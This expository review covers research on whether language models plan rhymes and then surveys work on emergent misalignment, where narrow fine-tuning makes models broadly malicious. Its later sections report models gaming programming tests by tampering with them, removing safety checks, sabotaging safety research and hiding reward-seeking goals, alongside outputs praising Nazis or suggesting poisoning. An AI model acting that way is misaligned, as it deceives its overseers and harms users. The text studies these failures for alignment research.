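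A year before the couplet experiment, theory allowed for a next-token predictor to plan, and evidence suggested that larger models would prepare more for later tokens. Nobody had used this to make a prediction about rhymes. The expectation that the model would improvise came from its writing one word at a time, which doesn't determine how it chooses each word.

Breadcrumbs could produce planning even if training never rewarded preparation. People who write verse often choose their words to lead up to a rhyme, so guessing the ending helps a model predict how the line begins. A myopic model could therefore benefit from representing "rabbit" at the line break. The couplet experiment can't show whether the planning came from breadcrumbs or from a reward for preparation. Researchers could test this by training ordinary and myopic copies of a model large enough to plan its rhymes, then editing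 the representation at the line break in both.

Pretraining weakens the pressure to plan in one way, because the model always receives the true text so far, whatever it predicted. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant". The model is penalized for that one mistake, but the text then supplies the "an", and the model can continue as if it had planned ahead. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its own poor choices.

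### Looking for plans in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment because Claude's weights are private. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues instead tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference at the end of a new line. This steered the rhyme in all the models, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed normally.

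Steering might change the rhyme only by changing the sound that the model looks up at the end of the line, which wouldn't require planning. To test for planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. For example, they cut "trick" from the end of "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If a model had written towards its rhyme, the rest of the line should make that rhyme more likely. It did in every model, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well, so Maar and colleagues concluded that even the smallest models plan.

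Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious about the Qwen-3 models they studied, which had 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In couplets, the larger models seemed to do roughly what Anthropic had expected of Claude, writing most of the second line with little planning. Features for "near the end of a line" then caused them to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Editing the rhyme features could change the ending in the 8- and 14-billion-weight models, with about 40% accuracy. But the words the models wrote after the edit made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

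Differences between the two teams' tests may explain their disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and continued to steer, which could hide a small contribution from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues' test removes that influence, but it also counts preparation that begins only a few words before the end. For instance, when they steered one model from "sing" to an ending in "-ight", it wrote "bathed in a golden light". Hanna and Ameisen also found some preparation like this, such as a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night". Together, the results support planning over a few words in open models, but not yet over whole lines.

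Planning one word ahead is easier to measure. Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" requires planning for the next word, "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely in these cases. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely where models had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. These middle-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism but did not use it reliably.

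In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) focused on the line break. They took a first line ending in "fright", pasted in activations from the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when they replaced the activations in every layer, with 20 samples for each of five such pairs of lines.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
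|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information at that position. The Llama model was larger and did not, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model does this. In the Gemma model, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word redirected 57% of rhymes, close to the 63% redirected by replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

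A model can plan without using the line break. The Llama model could consult the last word of the first line throughout the second, and the Gemma model could store a sound at the line break and use it only at the end of that second line. Maar and colleagues have evidence on this from Gemma2 9B, which can also be steered at the line break. In four couplets, they examined a point midway through the second line where steering changed the next words, for example from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Two attention heads that read the end of the first line accounted for 59% to 93% of the change. This is the closest result in an open model to the effect of "rabbit" on "like".

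Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the line-break edits on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found no planning there. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" fitted the original rhyme.

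Jacopin had selected features that promote a word as the next output, so this test could have missed a plan stored in other features. To avoid this, a second test replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its required rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin reads these results as a limit on how far the Claude finding extends, since all four models are much smaller than Claude.

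Claude's planning might come from the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Maar and colleagues found that models with this training generally scored higher on measures of planning. But steering at the line break worked in both the assistant and the purely pretrained versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Pretraining alone can therefore produce at least this part of the mechanism, though nobody has explained why it did so in these models and not in Llama or Qwen.

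## Narrow fine-tuning that made language models broadly misaligned

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model assistant, training it further on a small dataset for a particular job. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, people expect this to change how the model does that job and little else. But Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found in early 2025 that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on insecure code, it started praising Nazis and saying that AIs should enslave humans. They named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

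### Insecure code and the control datasets

The team found this by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, and had collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model fine-tuned on these examples rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment at 40, so the team checked whether it was misaligned. The model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but it gave malicious answers to harmless questions. For example, when a user complained about their husband, it suggested poisoning him.

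The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described several changes the team made to the training data to find the cause.

| Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Code with undisclosed flaws | Yes |
| Secure code | Almost none |
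| Flawed code that the user asks for, with a reason such as a security class | Almost none |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Almost none |
| Number sequences containing 666, 911 and the like | Yes, if the question is laid out like the training data |

Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. The important factor seems to be that the assistant hides the flaw from someone who might use the code. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, and the model trained to accept such requests answered ordinary questions normally, so the misalignment was not simply a loss of restraints.

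GPT-4.1 showed the effect more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, showed it less often. GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. Evans later suggested that weaker models may not understand why hiding a flaw from a novice is harmful.

### What people had expected

The team anticipated that people would call the result obvious afterwards. Before publishing, they gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Evans's summary that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Mixing the real results with plausible alternatives made it harder for respondents to guess which answer the team wanted. But Evans called it a little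 survey, and since it measured surprise, it doesn't show what the respondents expected instead.

Some of the reactions that thezvi collected are more specific. One commentator would have expected a general loss of ability and bad habits close to the training task, such as offering to hack something when asked to analyse code. Another had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That prediction was broadly right, but almost any side effect would have fitted it, whereas the model changed consistently towards stereotypical villainy.

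GPT-4o's behaviour refuted the expectation that the change would stay close to the training data, without anyone looking inside the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. Researchers then examined the model's activations to find out why it had happened.

### Features that rise with misalignment

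In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed that the effect is not limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of features like those that revealed the planned rhymes. They trained it on GPT-4o's pretraining text because they guessed that the concepts behind the change existed before fine-tuning. It produced 2.1 million features. The team measured how much each feature's average activation over 44 questions rose after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 candidates. They steered the model with each candidate and kept the ten that controlled misalignment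 most strongly.

The strongest of the ten activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others activate on sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or the banter of fictional characters. Adding the toxic persona vector to ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, the team limited the vector's strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

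The team picked these features for their steering effect, so it is less impressive that they steer well. The rise in the toxic persona feature is better evidence, because it separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. The models tested included some trained on subtly wrong advice, which the team had not used to rank the features.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, making a malicious character more active would lower the loss by making that advice more probable, but it would also bring out the character's other habits. The team also rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. This supports their account because a reward is a single number and can't specify a malicious character in any detail. The model's written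 reasoning sometimes included statements that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona.

### How easily the change reverses

A small amount of further training reversed the misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so it had kept some of what it learned from the insecure code.

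According to Evans, later work found that models that seem cured by such retraining can still give misaligned answers when a question resembles the original training data, for instance a Python coding request. Mixing good data with the bad can have a similar result. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal except that those with fish or seafood contained an undisclosed poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

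In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Answer length might also have contributed to GPT-4o's recovery, which would be worth checking.

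### Whether differently trained models share a direction

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for a single direction behind the effect in a smaller open model. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team made a steering vector from the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned.

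Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the original team found highly similar directions across datasets. Most cosine similarities were above 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. But those datasets all consisted of advice. When Li and colleagues added code datasets, the similarity often vanished.

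| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

They also ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. The claim of one shared direction therefore holds for datasets of similar form but not in general.

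This doesn't contradict the finding that the toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned GPT-4o. A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, such as their subject and layout, so two such vectors can point in different directions even if the same feature contributes to both. Wang and colleagues also found that the model trained on insecure code had the most unusual pattern of active features.

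Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and lowered the rates in misaligned models to nearly their original levels. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text associated with these features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining.

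### Training a model to misbehave in one subject only

Adopting a malicious character could have made the model broadly misaligned, but training could instead have taught it to misbehave only when writing code. In the post *Narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo and Turner investigated why it didn't by forcing a model to learn a narrow solution and comparing that with the general one.

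Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model give bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not remove the general misalignment while keeping the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and when there was enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

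Success required an extra term in the loss:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ · (divergence from the original model on other subjects)

The divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets how heavily it counts. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, the model could seem just as narrowly misaligned, but training had only kept the general misalignment too weak to show in its answers, and it reappeared when the researchers scaled up the learned weights.

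The team made three such pairs of narrow and general solutions. In one pair, each solution was a single vector added to the activations, and in the other two, each was a small set of added weights, with the original weights left unchanged. The team compared the solutions in three ways.

To measure *efficiency*, the researchers multiplied each solution by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller size than the narrow solution did, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's best.

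To measure *stability*, they mixed each solution **x** with noise **y** at right angles to it:

**x**′ = √(1 − ε²) **x** + ε**y**

If **y** is as long as **x**, the result keeps that length but points in a different direction. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8**x** + 0.6**y**. The loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level.

They also took trained narrow solutions, removed the extra term and continued training on the medical data. The models became broadly misaligned.

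This resembles the explanation of why networks add with waves, which is also that training favours the solution that achieves more for a given size of weights. Like the arguments about scheming, it is a simplicity argument, but it uses a quantity that researchers can measure.

One commenter was not surprised that the narrow solution had a higher loss, since adding a term to a loss usually makes the original part worse. The model's reversion to the general solution after the extra term was removed is better evidence, because training could instead have improved the narrow solution and kept it narrow.

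### Why the broader rule might fit better

It's still odd that a model which misbehaves everywhere should fit medical data better than one which misbehaves only in medicine. A member of the team suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions first, and that its occasional failures are expensive. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.55 in 95% of cases, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives it only 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.523, but so is its loss:

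0.95 × (−ln 0.55) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.80

A reader objected that language models are very good at telling what is medical, and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another replied that the model only needs to be slightly unsure, for example about whether jaw pain is a medical or a dental question, because any hedging raises the loss. If this is right, the narrow model should be less confident in bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

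### Whether this could have predicted the result

No one could have used the comparison to forecast emergent misalignment in 2025, because it requires training a general solution, which would already reveal the effect. The comparison also depends on the model having a compact way to represent misalignment in general, and Soligo and Turner leave open why it does. Someone who didn't know the model had such a representation could have reasoned from simplicity and predicted the opposite, since becoming bad at one thing looks like a smaller change than becoming bad at everything. Evans's interviewer at 80,000 Hours had this intuition.

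Evans's answer is based on how common different characters are in pretraining text. Suppose, to invent a number, that people who are malicious in general appear there 50 times as often as people who are malicious only when writing Python. Insecure code fits both equally well, so after seeing it, the generally malicious character is still 50 times as likely. The fine-tuning data contains no evidence against that character either, because every example shows bad behaviour. The poisoned fish recipes fit this account, since the normal recipes in the same dataset were evidence against general malice.

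The idea that a model adopts a whole character led to a new test. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, without including his name or politics. The model then called itself Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. An account that relies on harmful training examples would not predict this, because the training data contained no such examples.

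Researchers could also use the efficiency explanation to forecast how much emergent misalignment a new dataset will produce. They could add a misalignment vector from an earlier experiment to an unmodified model and measure how much this lowers the loss on the dataset. The datasets with the largest reduction should produce the most emergent misalignment.

### Rival explanations

Another explanation, from Jeremiah Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got just as strong an effect from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Evans reported the effect in models that had only been pretrained before the narrow fine-tuning.

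Li and colleagues reject the persona account and explain the effect as ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance from the training data. They recorded the original model's activations on 822 questions and measured their distance from the average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to the closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

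Unlike the efficiency measurements, the distances require no fine-tuned model, so they can help predict which questions will get bad answers. But the figure makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the layer with the best correlation. Distance also failed to predict how a model's answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it.

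Their argument against personas compares fine-tuned models with models told in the prompt to be evil. On a broader set of questions, the average correlation was −0.745 after fine-tuning but only −0.082 with the evil prompt, where results varied widely, from −0.663 in one model to +0.693 in another. Fine-tuning might also make a malicious persona more likely to appear the more a question resembles the training data. Both accounts would then be partly right, and Evans's finding that models behave worse when questions are formatted like the training data is consistent with either.

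*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of the assistant's role in producing it. The researchers put eight examples of bad advice in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32.4% of the model's scored answers were misaligned for financial advice and 33.8% for extreme sports. The rates were 0.7% and 1.0% when the same text appeared as documents. A model's behavior therefore seems to depend on who gives the bad advice, as the persona account suggests, though fine-tuning may work differently from examples in a prompt.

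### How widely the effect holds

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found enormous variation. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate after it, the score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

so a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Some of the change in the Ministral model may be lost ability, because it also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The Qwen model may have resisted because the fine-tuning method left a large part of its unusual architecture untouched.

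Fine-tuning on insecure code, which started this research, produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but it still raised the discrimination score by 0.18. The original result therefore does not generalize to all models fine-tuned on insecure code, and a model can change in ways that a few questions do not detect. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the behaviours.

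Claims about what happens inside the model during training are also less secure. Turner and colleagues had reported that the added weights suddenly change direction as misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw one such sudden change, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and their measurements rose and fell many times later in training. Evans's team had found that misaligned answers increased gradually from early in training.

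### A character or a goal

An agent with a goal pursues it in different situations, changing its methods as needed. The mouse in the maze, for example, often reached the cheese in new mazes by taking different routes. A character or tone can affect a model's answers in many situations without directing them towards any outcome.

Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that the models are playing a character. The strongest features respond to toxic speech and sarcasm, and steering with the toxic persona feature produces answers in the style of a comically evil villain. The same model can answer the same question helpfully one time and maliciously the next. As thezvi noted, the models' evil is not strategic, and their deceptive answers don't seem designed to fool anyone.

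Models that learn to cheat on tasks look more worrying in this respect. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but they were more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic let a model learn to cheat in realistic coding exercises. The model later tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called reward its real goal and planned to hide this from the user.

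This is closer to pursuing a goal, but a model playing a scheming character might write the same things. Researchers could test the difference by giving a model long tasks in which sabotage takes several coordinated steps that each look polite and ordinary, then blocking the first route it tries. If a misalignment vector encodes only a character, adding it should make the model's remarks and single choices worse but should not make it look for another route. If the vector encodes a goal, the model should keep finding new ways to reach the same result, even when its writing doesn't sound villainous.
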